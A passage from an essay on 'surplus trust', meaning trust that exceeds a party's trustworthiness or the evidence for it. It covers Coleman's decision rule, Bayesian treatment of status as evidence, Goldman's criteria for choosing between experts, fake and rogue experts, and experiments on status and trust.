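The threshold also depends on what happens if the trustor refuses. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) describes a version of the rule by Snijders and Keren that includes this outcome. Let x be the value to the trustor if the trustee honours her trust, z the value if it abuses her trust, and y the value if she does not trust at all. She should trust if p > (y − z)/(x − z). Suppose the old boilers are so dangerous that refusing the new one leaves the public 5 units worse off. With x = 1, z = −19 and y = −5, the threshold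 drops from 0.95 to 14/20, or 0.70. The regulator's surplus trust in the manufacturer is unchanged, and accepting still has an expected result of −1.00, but that is better than −5. A patient in an emergency room is often in this position, and may be right to let a surgeon operate even if she thinks too well of him.

James criticises Coleman's rule for leaving out alternatives to trust, such as insurance and monitoring. Suppose the regulator in the boiler example can pay 0.70 for a test that catches every unsafe boiler. The regulator believes the chance that a boiler is safe is 0.97, which would mean an expected loss of only 0.57 for the test to prevent, so it skips the test. The true chance is 0.90, so the test would have prevented an expected loss of 1.90. Testing would have given an expected result of +0.20, which is better than either accepting on trust or refusing.

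Even the otherwise harmless surplus in the table's second row can do harm this way. If the loss is 4 and a test costs 0.30, the regulator thinks the test would save 0.12, but it would save 0.40. The regulator would accept an untested boiler with or without the surplus, but the surplus leads it to skip a test worth doing.

In James's model, an employer either trusts a worker or pays to monitor him, and a worker caught shirking loses his wage. Some workers who would shirk if trusted do the job if monitored. So an estimate of how likely workers are to do the job, if based on monitored work, will be too high once the monitoring stops. Similarly, a regulator that has inspected a manufacturer for ten years and found no faults has good evidence of how it behaves when inspected. If the regulator then treats that record as a reason to stop inspecting, it may have surplus trust in the manufacturer,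 even though the record is accurate.

Coleman's rule is better as a standard for judging decisions than as a description of how people make them. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust Versus Rationality*, argue from experiments with economic games that people trust partly because they think they should, and less because they have weighed gain against loss. A patient who feels it would be insulting to doubt her doctor may follow his advice at odds she would refuse in a bet. She can still use the rule to estimate how much she is likely to lose by being polite.

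### Too little trust

The regulator in the table's last row trusts too little. It puts the chance at 0.90 when the true chance is 0.97, so it refuses a boiler it should have accepted and gives up an expected gain of 0.40. The refusal causes no accident, so the loss may go unnoticed.

Coleman reports a real case that may be similar, involving about a hundred craftsmen around Nuremberg who made musical instruments. After many of them had painful experiences with apprentices, nearly all decided to train no more young people and to let their crafts die with them. They had stopped trusting the young as a class to put up with the long and tedious training. Coleman doesn't say how many apprentices had given up, so it is hard to tell whether the craftsmen were wrong. But judging every applicant by his age, like trusting every doctor by his title, ignores how individuals differ. A craftsman who takes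 no apprentices also gets no new evidence about them, so he may never learn what he missed by trusting too little, whereas someone who trusts too much will usually find out when the trustee fails.

Mistaken distrust can also dishonour people who deserved trust and lose the knowledge they could have passed on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia adds that philosophers have written more about mistaken trust, presumably because they think it does more harm. On Coleman's rule, it doesn't always do more harm. In the boiler example, trusting too much has an expected loss of 1.00 and trusting too little has one of 0.40, but trusting too little would be the worse mistake if the gain were large and the possible loss small.

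### Credulity, credibility and not asking questions

Surplus trust concerns one trustor, one trustee and one task. It differs from credulity, which is a person's general tendency to believe others too readily. A suspicious auditor can trust her own bank too much, and a credulous man can have hardly any surplus trust if he lives among honest and competent people.

Credibility excess is closer to surplus trust. The term comes from work on testimonial injustice, which Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) describes as a speaker receiving an unfair deficit of credibility because the hearer is prejudiced. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) attributes to Fricker the view that a hearer should match her judgement of a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. By that standard, a speaker has a credibility excess when the hearer believes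 him more than the evidence supports. This is a form of surplus trust, but it is limited to what people say. A patient can also trust a surgeon's skill too much, even if he has told her nothing false about it.

Work on credibility excess is mostly about whom it wrongs. Fricker treats testimonial injustice as a matter of too little credibility. Emmalon Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that excess can wrong the speaker too, when positive stereotypes lead hearers to inflate the credibility of people from marginalised groups. Luzzi gives the example of someone whom others call on, against their will, to speak for their whole social group. José Medina is concerned with the people who lose by comparison. In his cases, as Luzzi summarises them, giving one social group too much credibility goes together with giving another too little. Yap (2017), in *Credibility Excess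 and the Social Imaginary in Cases of Sexual Assault*, similarly argues that people should consider the excess credibility many perpetrators receive as well as the deficit many victims suffer.

Medina's point follows from arithmetic when two people contradict each other. If a doctor says that he warned a patient about a risk and she says that he did not, someone who is 97 per cent sure of the doctor's account can be at most 3 per cent sure of hers. Trusting one of them too much then means trusting the other too little. If their statements are compatible, a hearer can trust both too much. But disputes about whether an institution is trustworthy usually involve contradiction, because someone has accused it and it has denied the charge. Surplus trust in the institution then makes its critics, who may have the evidence that would reduce the surplus, seem less believable than they are.

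The paper on the distribution of epistemic goods argues that matching credibility to the evidence is not enough to prevent testimonial injustice. If so, a hearer could have no surplus trust in anyone and still treat some speakers unjustly. This is consistent with the definition of surplus trust, which covers errors about reliability, not everything that speakers and hearers owe one another.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust, in objects as well as people, in which a person stops asking whether something will do its job. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, since there is nowhere else to step, but she does not trust it in this sense, because she tests it before putting her weight on it. On an ordinary path, she trusts the ground and walks along thinking about other things.

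Such trust is not always surplus. The path is firm, and the walker would gain nothing by prodding it. Nguyen argues that people have limited minds and must often stop questioning things to cope with the world at all. Someone can also ask questions and still have surplus trust. An anxious patient might question her doctor at every visit and come away each time with too high an opinion of him.

But not asking questions makes surplus trust last longer. Nguyen mentions climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope. The rope's safety depends on how people have used and abused it since it was made, so the manufacturer's intentions do not settle the matter. A climber who had good reason to stop thinking about the rope when it was new may have surplus trust in it five years later, because the rope has worn and her attitude has not changed. She makes the same mistake as the loyal friend, though by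 never looking for bad news rather than by ignoring it.

### Whether trust is a quantity

This arithmetic may seem misguided, because trust doesn't come in units. For Baier, trust involves depending on another's good will, and for Hawley, it involves taking the other person to have a commitment. Neither looks like a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism of views, like Coleman's, that treat trust as an assessment of risk, which is that they don't distinguish trust from mere reliance. A regulator could calculate that a manufacturer will probably tell the truth for fear of prosecution, and rely on it for that reason, without trusting it in Baier's sense.

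The criticism of treating trust as only a probability is fair, but surplus trust requires only that trust include some expectation about what the trustee will do, and that this expectation can be stronger or weaker. Baier's patient expects good will from her doctor, and she can expect more of it than he has. Nguyen does not think of trust as a prediction. For him, trusting something means having a general disposition not to question it, but this disposition can also be stronger or weaker. On his account, surplus trust would mean questioning something less than its reliability warrants.

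We can roughly estimate how strong the expectation is from a person's choices. If she would rely on a firm when she stands to gain 1 and lose 19, but not when she stands to gain 1 and lose 99, then on Coleman's rule she puts the chance that it performs between 0.95 and 0.99. This works only if she chooses by weighing gain and loss. Dunning and colleagues describe findings that are a problem for this method, because someone who relies on a doctor out of a sense of duty will look more confident than she is. Someone who holds back because she fears risk will look less confident than she is.

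In practice, precise figures for surplus trust are useful mostly as illustrations, and a comparison is often enough to show that someone's trust is mistaken. If a patient is equally confident in two surgeons, and one has twice the complication rate of the other on similar patients, she is wrong about at least one of them. This alone does not show whether she trusts one too much or the other too little. Adding up a person's trust in a hospital's surgery, billing and record-keeping would be misleading, because she may trust one too much and another too little, and a total or average would hide both errors.

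Opinion surveys measure trust but not trustworthiness. Coleman begins his lecture with polls on how much confidence Americans had in the people running nine kinds of institution, including medicine, the military and major companies. Between 1966 and 1976, the share with "a great deal of confidence" rose for television news, stayed roughly level for the press and fell for the other seven. The polls cannot show whether the public had been trusting too much before or was trusting too little afterwards. Coleman declined to judge whether people were right to withdraw trust from political leaders.

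### How much trust is best

Most research on trust in institutions treats more trust as better. *The “Dark Side” of Institutional Trust* (Neal, Shockley and Schilke, 2016) calls this an optimistic bias and suggests that there may be an optimal level of trust. Its main evidence is a 2011 study of buyers and suppliers by Villena, Revilla and Choi, which found that performance was best at a moderate level of social capital.

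This is weak evidence that trust has an optimal level. Social capital includes more than trust, and firms that buy from one another differ greatly from citizens who depend on a court or a health service. Neal and colleagues acknowledge that the subject needs more research.

Another difficulty with the idea that moderate trust is best is that the right level depends on the institution. Moderate trust is too little for a court that is almost always fair and too much for one that takes bribes. Neal and colleagues are more accurate when they write of trust that is "uncalibrated" in the direction of too high, since calibration means matching trust to the institution. A moderate level may still be best on average for a group of institutions of mixed quality, but a citizen who can tell them apart will do better to trust some a great deal and others hardly at all.

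Neal and colleagues have stronger material on the harms of too much trust. They cite research suggesting that people with high trust are less likely to think critically or question assumptions. Highly trusted institutions also face less monitoring. These effects reinforce each other, because an institution that nobody watches can get worse without losing any trust, and its critics then have little evidence to present.

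The energy company Enron is a well-known example. Before it went bankrupt, it advertised its managers' academic credentials and charitable work, its innovative business model and its rising share price, while withholding information about many of its business practices. An ordinary investor who read what Enron published may have trusted the company about as much as the available evidence supported. Her trust exceeded Enron's trustworthiness mainly because the company withheld the evidence that mattered. Professional analysts had less excuse. Many took comfort from other analysts' "buy" recommendations, and an analyst who counts ten borrowed opinions as ten separate pieces of evidence trusts the company more than the evidence supports, as well as more than it deserves.

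In the early 1990s, the telephone company AT&T bought the computer maker NCR, and the purchase destroyed value. Neal and colleagues report that people often blame AT&T's failure to see NCR's true condition. They add that investors generally know that companies make themselves look good before a sale. A buyer who knows this can evidently still trust too much, because she has to work out how much this particular seller is hiding. Bernard Madoff's investors lost out in a $65 billion fraud that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. For years, the statements and payments they received were apparently evidence that he was trustworthy, but he had produced them himself.

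Surplus trust can also lead people to give up their say in public decisions. In an experiment by Shockley and Fairdosi, participants read about a ballot proposal in either complex or simple language. Those who read the complex version reported more trust in the agencies that drafted the proposal and were less likely to say they would vote on it. The experiment doesn't show that the extra trust put them off voting, because confusing language could have caused both. But the participants learned nothing about the agencies' competence from the difficult language, so their added trust looks unwarranted.

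Critics who try to prevent these harms by reducing trust in an institution may also reduce t, the actual chance that it performs. Coleman points out that trustors often supply the resources that a trustee needs to succeed. A bank works with its depositors' money, and if they all withdraw it at once, even a sound bank can fail. Their distrust then seems justified, although it helped to cause the failure. Someone who wants to remove surplus trust in a bank therefore has to allow for the possibility that t will fall too.

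Coleman worried more about trust shrinking too far than about it growing too far. He thought that people who withdraw trust from one place tend to put it somewhere else, and he suggested that charismatic leaders often rise when people have lost faith in existing institutions. His examples include Sabbatai Sevi, whom many Jews took for the messiah in the 1660s, and Adolf Hitler. These examples are at most suggestive, since Coleman does not count the times when trust collapsed and no such leader appeared. But if he is right that trust moves elsewhere, people who lose trust in doctors or regulators can end up with more surplus trust than before, because they may turn to someone who deserves their trust even less.

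## How status produces more trust than merit supports

A regulator that puts the chance that a boiler is safe at 0.97 when the true chance is 0.90 may have misread a test report or given too much weight to the manufacturer's reputation. A good reputation usually has some basis, so people who can't examine the manufacturer's work use it as evidence of quality. Surplus trust arises when they treat that evidence as stronger than it is.

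### From respect to trust

People can gain high standing in a group through dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, or through prestige, which is respect that others give freely. Desmond, in *Status Distrust of Scientific Experts*, takes this distinction from the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001). On this account, people earn prestige by having skills that benefit others. The group then expects them to teach those skills or use them for the common good, and may punish those who don't. Some anthropologists call this a service-for-prestige norm.

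Suppose a village healer cures several people, who respect her for it. A newcomer who has never seen her treat anyone notices how the others defer to her and infers that she is competent. He also knows that the villagers expect a respected healer to look after the sick, so he infers that she is committed to looking after him. He bases both beliefs on how other people treat her.

The newcomer's reasoning, though sensible, can easily go wrong. The villagers may respect the healer for her family, or for cures she performed twenty years ago. She may be good at setting bones, while he needs treatment for a fever. The village may have stopped holding its healers to the norm. Desmond adds that prestigious people can use their allies to become dominant, and that a high rank in a company often involves both prestige and dominance. If the villagers defer to the healer partly because they are afraid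 to oppose her, the newcomer will mistake their fear for respect.

Scientists appear to have high prestige. In a 2019 Ipsos poll across 23 countries, 60 per cent of respondents trusted scientists, the most for any of 17 occupations, while 9 per cent trusted politicians. Desmond uses public trust as a proxy for scientists' status. That may be reasonable for his purposes, but the poll then cannot show that status causes trust, because the same figure would be measuring both.

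### Status as a sign and status as a prize

Sociologists disagree about what a profession's status is evidence of. Eliot Freidson, as Desmond describes his account, holds that professionals serve an ideal such as health or justice by applying abstract knowledge that is hard to acquire. Outsiders cannot tell whether professionals have applied it well, so professionals must judge their own work, and clients must trust them to do so. The ideal is supposed to justify this trust. On this view, high status reflects how much society values the service, and clients can reasonably take it as a sign of trustworthiness.

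Magali Larson thinks that professions compete for status and that their talk of service and expertise is mainly a way to win it. The example of nineteenth-century town doctors supports her view, since they were about as bad at curing disease as medical charlatans, but only the doctors had society's respect. Similar critics also point out that medical bodies have been very effective at resisting public cost controls, which would limit doctors' incomes.

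The town doctor is good evidence that a profession can acquire status without competence, but weaker evidence about doctors today, who can cure far more. The winner of a struggle for status may also be trustworthy. Desmond notes that a scientist who cares only about status may still publish true claims, because false ones could damage his career. A profession's trustworthiness depends on whether it awards status for good work, and Larson's history gives outsiders a reason to check.

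Desmond also quotes the saying that behind every great fortune there is a crime. It is often attributed to Balzac, but his own remark applied only to great fortunes with no apparent cause. Distrust of status should be limited in the same way, to status with no apparent cause. A surgeon's senior post is better evidence of her skill if patients can find out that the hospital appointed her for her results.

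### How much status should raise trust

Freidson and Larson can both be partly right, because trustworthy and untrustworthy parties can both have high status. The question for a trustor is how much more common it is among the trustworthy. Let M mean that a party is trustworthy and S that it has high status. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a high-status party is trustworthy:

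P(M | S) = P(S | M) P(M) / [P(S | M) P(M) + P(S | not M) P(not M)]

Suppose that 70 of every 100 parties are trustworthy, and that 80 per cent of the trustworthy and 60 per cent of the untrustworthy have high status. These figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| | High status | Low status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
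| **Total** | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Of the 74 high-status parties, 56 are trustworthy, or about 0.76. A trustor who knows these rates should raise her confidence from 0.70 to 0.76 when she learns that a party has high status. The increase is small because most untrustworthy parties have high status too.

Another trustor believes that 90 per cent of trustworthy parties have high status and only 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones do. Her confidence in a high-status party rises to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong rates. If her evidence supports the true rates, her trust is about 0.16 higher than that evidence warrants.

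This surplus can change her decision. For the boiler with a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 4, the threshold for accepting was 0.80, so she accepts at 0.91 but would have refused at 0.76.

She also trusts low-status parties too little. In the table, 14 of the 26 (about 0.54) are trustworthy, but her rates give a chance of only about 0.23. If a little-known engineer warns her that a famous manufacturer's boiler is dangerous, she will be too ready to dismiss him.

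She may have got the rates so wrong because she estimated them from the failures she has heard about. Highly trusted institutions face less monitoring, so their failures are less likely to come to light. If she hears about most of the unlicensed quacks who harm patients but few of the eminent surgeons who do, high status will look rarer among the untrustworthy than it is.

### When status is worth faking

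If trustors rely on status, untrustworthy parties have a reason to acquire it. Suppose the share of untrustworthy parties with high status rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the same share as among trustworthy parties. A high-status party is then trustworthy with probability 0.70, the same as any other party. If the share rises to 90 per cent, the probability falls to about 0.67, and high status becomes a mild reason for suspicion. A trustor who learned the old rates and still trusts high-status parties at 0.76 now has surplus trust in them.

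Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* describes several ways to fake expertise. People assume that someone in a white coat is an expert on many medical and scientific subjects. Sham institutions hand out credentials, and some professional ratings list everyone who pays to be included as "excellent". Industries have set up journals that look peer-reviewed to bolster the credentials of people who support their position.

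Some kinds of status are much harder to fake than others. Anyone can buy a plaque, but a surgeon has to complete years of supervised training, which an incompetent trainee will probably struggle to finish. But this training mostly tests competence, so a skilled surgeon who recommends unnecessary operations for the fee can complete it as easily as an honest one.

### Endorsements that repeat one source

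A high-status party often has many endorsements, and people tend to find ten more convincing than one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves that the extra nine may be worth nothing. Let X mean that one source endorses a manufacturer and Y that a second source does. The strength of the two endorsements together is the ratio

P(X and Y | M) / P(X and Y | not M) = [P(X | M) / P(X | not M)] × [P(Y | X and M) / P(Y | X and not M)]

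The first fraction on the right is the strength of the first endorsement alone. If the second source repeats the first equally often whether or not the manufacturer is trustworthy, the second fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. The result is the same whether it repeats 80 per cent of the first source's endorsements or 40 per cent.

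Suppose the first source endorses 80 per cent of trustworthy manufacturers and 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones. Its endorsement raises a trustor's confidence from 0.70 to 0.76, as status did in the table. If two other sources copy it and she counts all three as independent, her confidence reaches about 0.85. With ten sources in total, it reaches about 0.98, although she has evidence from only one. The analysts who relied on one another's recommendations of Enron made a similar mistake.

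A second endorsement does add support if its source might have caught an error in the first. A second engineer could catch one by testing the boiler himself or by checking the first engineer's report for mistakes. Goldman thinks laypeople can often assume this much independence among scientists, who are expected to criticise each other.

The philosopher John Pollock proposed a more generous rule, under which people may treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejects it because people who work in the same field often take their views from the same third person. His objection seems even stronger when applied to marks of status. A hospital may hire a doctor because of her degree, a newspaper may interview her because she works at the hospital, and a prize committee may notice her because of the interview. Her patients see four distinctions, but if nobody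 after the medical school examined her work, the last three add little evidence that she is a good doctor.

### What a novice can use instead

People could avoid these errors by ignoring status and looking for better evidence, but laypeople often have trouble finding it. Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts and can't rely on his own opinions about their field. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, the two experts' interests, and their track records.

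A novice usually cannot judge the arguments directly, because he doesn't know whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. He can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise. Goldman gives less weight to quick and fluent answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Guerrero is more sceptical and argues that a coach can teach an expert to reply confidently to every objection, even when the expert has no real answer. A novice who cannot follow the content may be unable to tell such replies from real answers.

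Experts who agree may be copying one another, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Experts' appraisals of another expert, including degrees and licences, have a similar weakness. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because institutions award it to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the institutions consider fundamental. But qualified people can share an error, as the eugenicists did. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their credentials.

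Information about interests is often easier to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap could exist because companies paid for studies of their more promising drugs. Knowing about interests helps less when both experts have them, and even less when a whole field shares a bias that outsiders cannot see.

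Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot yet check an astronomer's prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether she was right. Drivers can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair works without knowing how he chose it. An expert with many such successes is unlikely to have been guessing, and a novice can then extend some trust to the people she has trained. But novices seldom have such a record when they need it, and a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot look for one.

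Credentials are easier to check than merit. A patient can read her doctor's degree on the wall in a few seconds, while finding out how his past patients fared might take weeks, if the figures exist at all. Relying on status is therefore often a reasonable way to save effort, but it leads to surplus trust when the patient forgets how little she has checked.

### Experts with interests of their own

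Guerrero focuses on what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which an expert knows much more than the listener, both of them know it, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. One example is a mechanic who recommends a repair he will be paid for. Guerrero thinks people are often in such contexts, perhaps most of the time, but admits that there are no good data on how often.

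He separates four questions that a listener may need to answer: whether a speaker is an expert, whether she is more of an expert than somebody else, whether she believes what she is saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Good credentials help with the first question and sometimes with the second, but very little with the third. A certificate on a garage wall gives a driver some reason to think that the mechanic can tell a worn brake from a sound one, but it is hardly any evidence that the mechanic is being honest about the driver's brakes.

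Status can lead to surplus trust even when nobody has faked it, because the trustor may treat good evidence of competence as if it were also evidence of honesty. Suppose she puts the chance that a certified mechanic is competent at 0.95 and the chance that a competent mechanic is honest at 0.80. She should then put the chance of an honest and competent diagnosis at 0.76. If the certificate makes her forget about honesty, she will put it at 0.95.

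Disclosing the mechanic's interest does not solve the problem, because the driver already knew the mechanic wanted to be paid. Guerrero wants a record of each expert's successes and another of her integrity, which would cover faked data and paid opinions that contradict her other statements, among other things. He suggests a public database of experts, run by a neutral body that checks the entries. This would give novices more evidence of merit, though Guerrero acknowledges it would be hard to keep the database's funding from corrupting it.

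Sometimes an institution can align an expert's interests with everyone else's. Guerrero mentions the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines from the Y2K computer bug, who were to be in the air when the year 2000 began. Passengers had less need to judge the officials' honesty, because the officials would share the danger if they were wrong.

### Real credentials and unreliable advice

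*Misplaced trust in expertise* argues that many people with false scientific beliefs want expert advice but take it from the wrong person. People often blame the spread of such beliefs on a loss of public trust in experts, but the paper cites American surveys in which the share of adults with a good deal of confidence in scientists was 76 per cent in early 2016 and 77 per cent in 2021.

The paper describes three kinds of people whom novices mistake for reliable experts. Fake experts lack the relevant competence. One of the paper's examples is Del Bigtree, a television and film producer without medical training who became an influential opponent of vaccines and runs an organisation he founded. Epistemic trespassers are experts who make claims far outside their field, such as an engineer who promotes cures for Covid-19. Rogue experts have the relevant competence but systematically make claims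 on some topic that the evidence does not support.

Rogue experts are probably the most dangerous of these because their status is real. They have degrees and past achievements, and they may have been reliable for years. Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and later made wild claims about homeopathy and vaccines. A layperson who looked him up would have found one of the highest honours in science. The prize was good evidence about his earlier work, but his later claims didn't deserve the same trust.

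An expert can be wrong without being a rogue expert. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars, which turned out to be an illusion. His contemporaries thought his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell used the same observations to argue forcefully that intelligent aliens had dug irrigation canals, and other astronomers recognised that he had gone far beyond the evidence. A reader who trusted either man would have been misled, but according to the paper, only trust in Lowell was misplaced.

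The paper also argues that philosophers are too harsh when they blame laypeople's gullibility, since a responsible person can be misled by someone with real qualifications. This is convincing for rogue experts, at least until their reputations collapse. The evidence about how much misinformation these experts cause is weaker. The paper relies partly on its authors' experience that people with false beliefs about vaccines often cite these experts in defense. But those people may have chosen an authority who agreed with what they already believed, in which case the expert's status gave them a respectable reason for the belief but didn't cause it.

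### Experiments on status and trust

Experiments can show whether status causes trust, because researchers can change a person's status and keep everything else the same. In one, researchers told 467 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that they would be testing a collaboration platform. Each worker read comments about a fictitious future partner, supposedly written by the partner's former teammates. The comments described the partner as respected or not, and as having or lacking power over the team's bonuses. The workers then rated the partner's ability, benevolence, integrity and general trustworthiness.

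Two further experiments used a trust game, in which a player hands over resources and hopes that the other player will return some. A fourth measured how closely participants monitored a partner for cheating. Across all four experiments combined, participants distrusted partners who had power but not respect more than partners with any other combination of the two. Respect therefore seems to matter a great deal when the trustee has power, perhaps because people wonder how someone whom nobody respects gained power.

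Two other experiments compared firms of low, middle and high status, and found that trust did not rise in a straight line with status. Perceived benevolence and integrity accounted for the higher trust in middle-status firms, while perceived ability and integrity accounted for trust in high-status ones. People evidently do not treat status as a general measure of merit. The calculation with 80 and 60 per cent is therefore too simple, because it treats trustworthiness as a single quality. A better one would use separate rates for competence and commitment, since a firm's fame may be decent evidence of competence but poor evidence of commitment.

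None of these results shows that people trust high-status parties too much. If status is more common among trustworthy parties than untrustworthy ones, Bayes' rule justifies trusting high-status parties more, so the increase in trust could be too large, too small or exactly right. When the partner is invented, there is no actual trustworthiness to compare the increase with. The comments in the first experiment also mixed status with merit, since former teammates who respect someone have presumably seen her work. A worker who trusted the respected partner more may have been responding sensibly to a good reference.

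A trust game with real partners would come closer to measuring the excess. Researchers could record how much high-status and low-status partners return, then compare this with what the other players expected. If players expect high-status partners to return 60 per cent and those partners return 45, the 15-point difference is surplus trust measured against trustworthiness. To tell whether players also trusted more than their evidence supported, the researchers would need to know what each player had previously seen of such partners.

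## When trusting on status is reasonable

If high-status partners in a trust game really do return more than other people, a player who knows nothing else about them is right to expect more. Patients and clients are often in that player's position. Buchanan doubts that status trust is worth as much as doctors suppose, but there is a good argument for it:

1. Most people cannot assess an expert's merit directly.
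2. If they refused to trust experts whose merit they had not assessed, they would lose most of what they could know.
3. Choosing experts by status gives better results than choosing by chance.
4. So it is often reasonable to trust an expert because of the expert's status.

The argument supports only partial trust. A patient who is certain of a diagnosis only because a doctor made it has surplus trust, even if the doctor's status is good evidence for the diagnosis.

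### What laypeople can check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. A layperson typically hasn't done the research behind such a belief, couldn't do it, and may be unable to judge or even follow it. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never grasp the evidence for relativity.

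A patient could ask other people about her doctor, but doctors are best placed to judge one another. If another physician recommends her doctor, she is relying on two experts instead of one. She might catch an obvious quack by asking good questions, but to confirm a subtler suspicion she would generally have to know what doctors know.

In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes a dilemma about how to define an expert. If an expert is anyone society treats as an authority, experts are easy to find, but some of them are unreliable. Defining experts as people who are usually right means they deserve deference, but laypeople then have trouble finding them, because checking whether someone has been right takes independent knowledge of the subject.

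The first premise still has exceptions. Anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check Goldman's eclipse prediction, and drivers can tell whether a repaired car starts. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) cites ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, as evidence that even marginalised groups can successfully challenge credentialed experts in highly technical fields. Such challenges probably take a great deal of organisation and work, and they succeed only on a narrow range of questions.

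The premise is true of most people on most subjects, partly for lack of ability and partly for lack of time. Hardwig grants that he could avoid depending on some experts, and perhaps on any one of them, but not on all of them at once. A patient can't investigate everyone she relies on in a given week, but she should still ask something about the surgeon who will operate on her.

### What people would lose by refusing

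Immanuel Kant advised people to think for themselves. Hardwig replies that someone who did this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Even scientists cannot do it, and his example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Someone who lived long enough to repeat all the work alone would finish long after the result was obsolete.

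Hardwig calls beliefs of this sort beliefs without evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) rejects that description but accepts that people depend on experts, and Worsnip points out that a reliable person's statement is evidence for what she states. This view fits better with the idea of surplus trust, because if an expert's word is evidence, it has a certain strength, and a listener can give it too much weight.

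Tyler Burge holds that people need no evidence about a speaker before they believe what the speaker says. His Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2018) states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, is that people are entitled to accept what someone asserts if they understand it and have no stronger reasons not to. The opposing view, usually associated with David Hume, is that they first need grounds for thinking the speaker sincere and competent. Burge argues, roughly, that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth. Graham doubts that this justification succeeds. One difficulty is that even a perfectly rational speaker may have good reasons to lie.

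Even if Burge is right, his principle gives little support to trusting people for their status. It entitles a patient to believe a stranger at a bus stop just as it entitles her to believe a doctor. If the two contradict each other, each statement is a reason against accepting the other, and she needs something else to decide between them. She can use the doctor's status to decide only if status correlates with being right, which is the third premise.

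Widespread deference also does harm that no single person notices. Worsnip mentions the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to groups whose members are each more likely than not to be right. If 101 people each have a 0.6 chance of judging a question correctly and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 100 of them copy the remaining one, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. This is a good reason for jurors not to copy their foreman, but a poor reason for laypeople to vote on how to read a pathology slide, since most of them would do no better than guess.

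### Better than chance

Hardwig supports the third premise by claiming only that a layperson who mistakenly picks a lesser expert over a greater one still gets a better opinion than his own. He defines an expert as someone who has inquired into a subject systematically and at length. He expects experts to make fewer and smaller mistakes than laypeople wherever sustained inquiry is necessary and effective.

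Trusting on status is reasonable only if the field's methods of inquiry are effective, and this condition is easy to overlook. An astrologer may have studied for thirty years and be the most respected in the country, but her forecasts will be no better than a beginner's. Eugenicists were also mistaken despite years of studying heredity. When a whole field is mistaken, a layperson who chooses whom to believe by status may get the most learned version of the mistake and be more confident in it than if he had guessed.

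Neither Hardwig nor Worsnip gives figures for how often high-status experts are reliable. High-status surgeons and structural engineers probably are, since they have to pass demanding tests and their worst failures are hard to hide. The reliability of high-status pundits is much less certain, since they can become famous without anyone checking their predictions.

How often status trust is reasonable also depends on how much people have at stake, because status may predict trustworthiness better than chance but still not well enough. With the invented rates used earlier, learning that a party had high status raised the chance that it was trustworthy only from 0.70 to 0.76. Under Coleman's rule, a patient who would gain as much from good advice as she would lose from bad advice needs a chance above 0.50, so 0.76 is enough. If she would lose nine times as much as she would gain, for instance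 because the operation is irreversible, she needs a chance above 0.90 and should look for more evidence if she can wait.

Some philosophers think laypeople should go further and put their own judgement aside entirely. Worsnip reports their reasoning that people overrate their own opinions, so anyone who weighs an expert's view against their own will favour their own too much, and would make fewer mistakes by simply believing the expert. Jennifer Lackey objects that an expert might say something obviously absurd. Her objection is strong when laypeople rely on a single expert, but a broad consensus weakens it because true scientific claims can sound absurd too. When experts disagree widely, Michael Huemer advises suspending judgement, since a layperson probably can't answer a question that the experts couldn't.

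Hardwig is nearly as strict. In his view, a layperson may raise an objection, but the expert decides whether it is a good one. He makes an exception for objections to the expert's motives. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is protecting colleagues or has given in to pressure from them. Hardwig says these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves. If Guerrero is right that people often deal with experts whose interests differ from theirs, this exception will often give them grounds to ask for more than status.

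### Whether deceived people should have trusted less

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues that the victims in two academic fraud cases were wrong to blame themselves, as fraud victims often do, for not seeing it coming.

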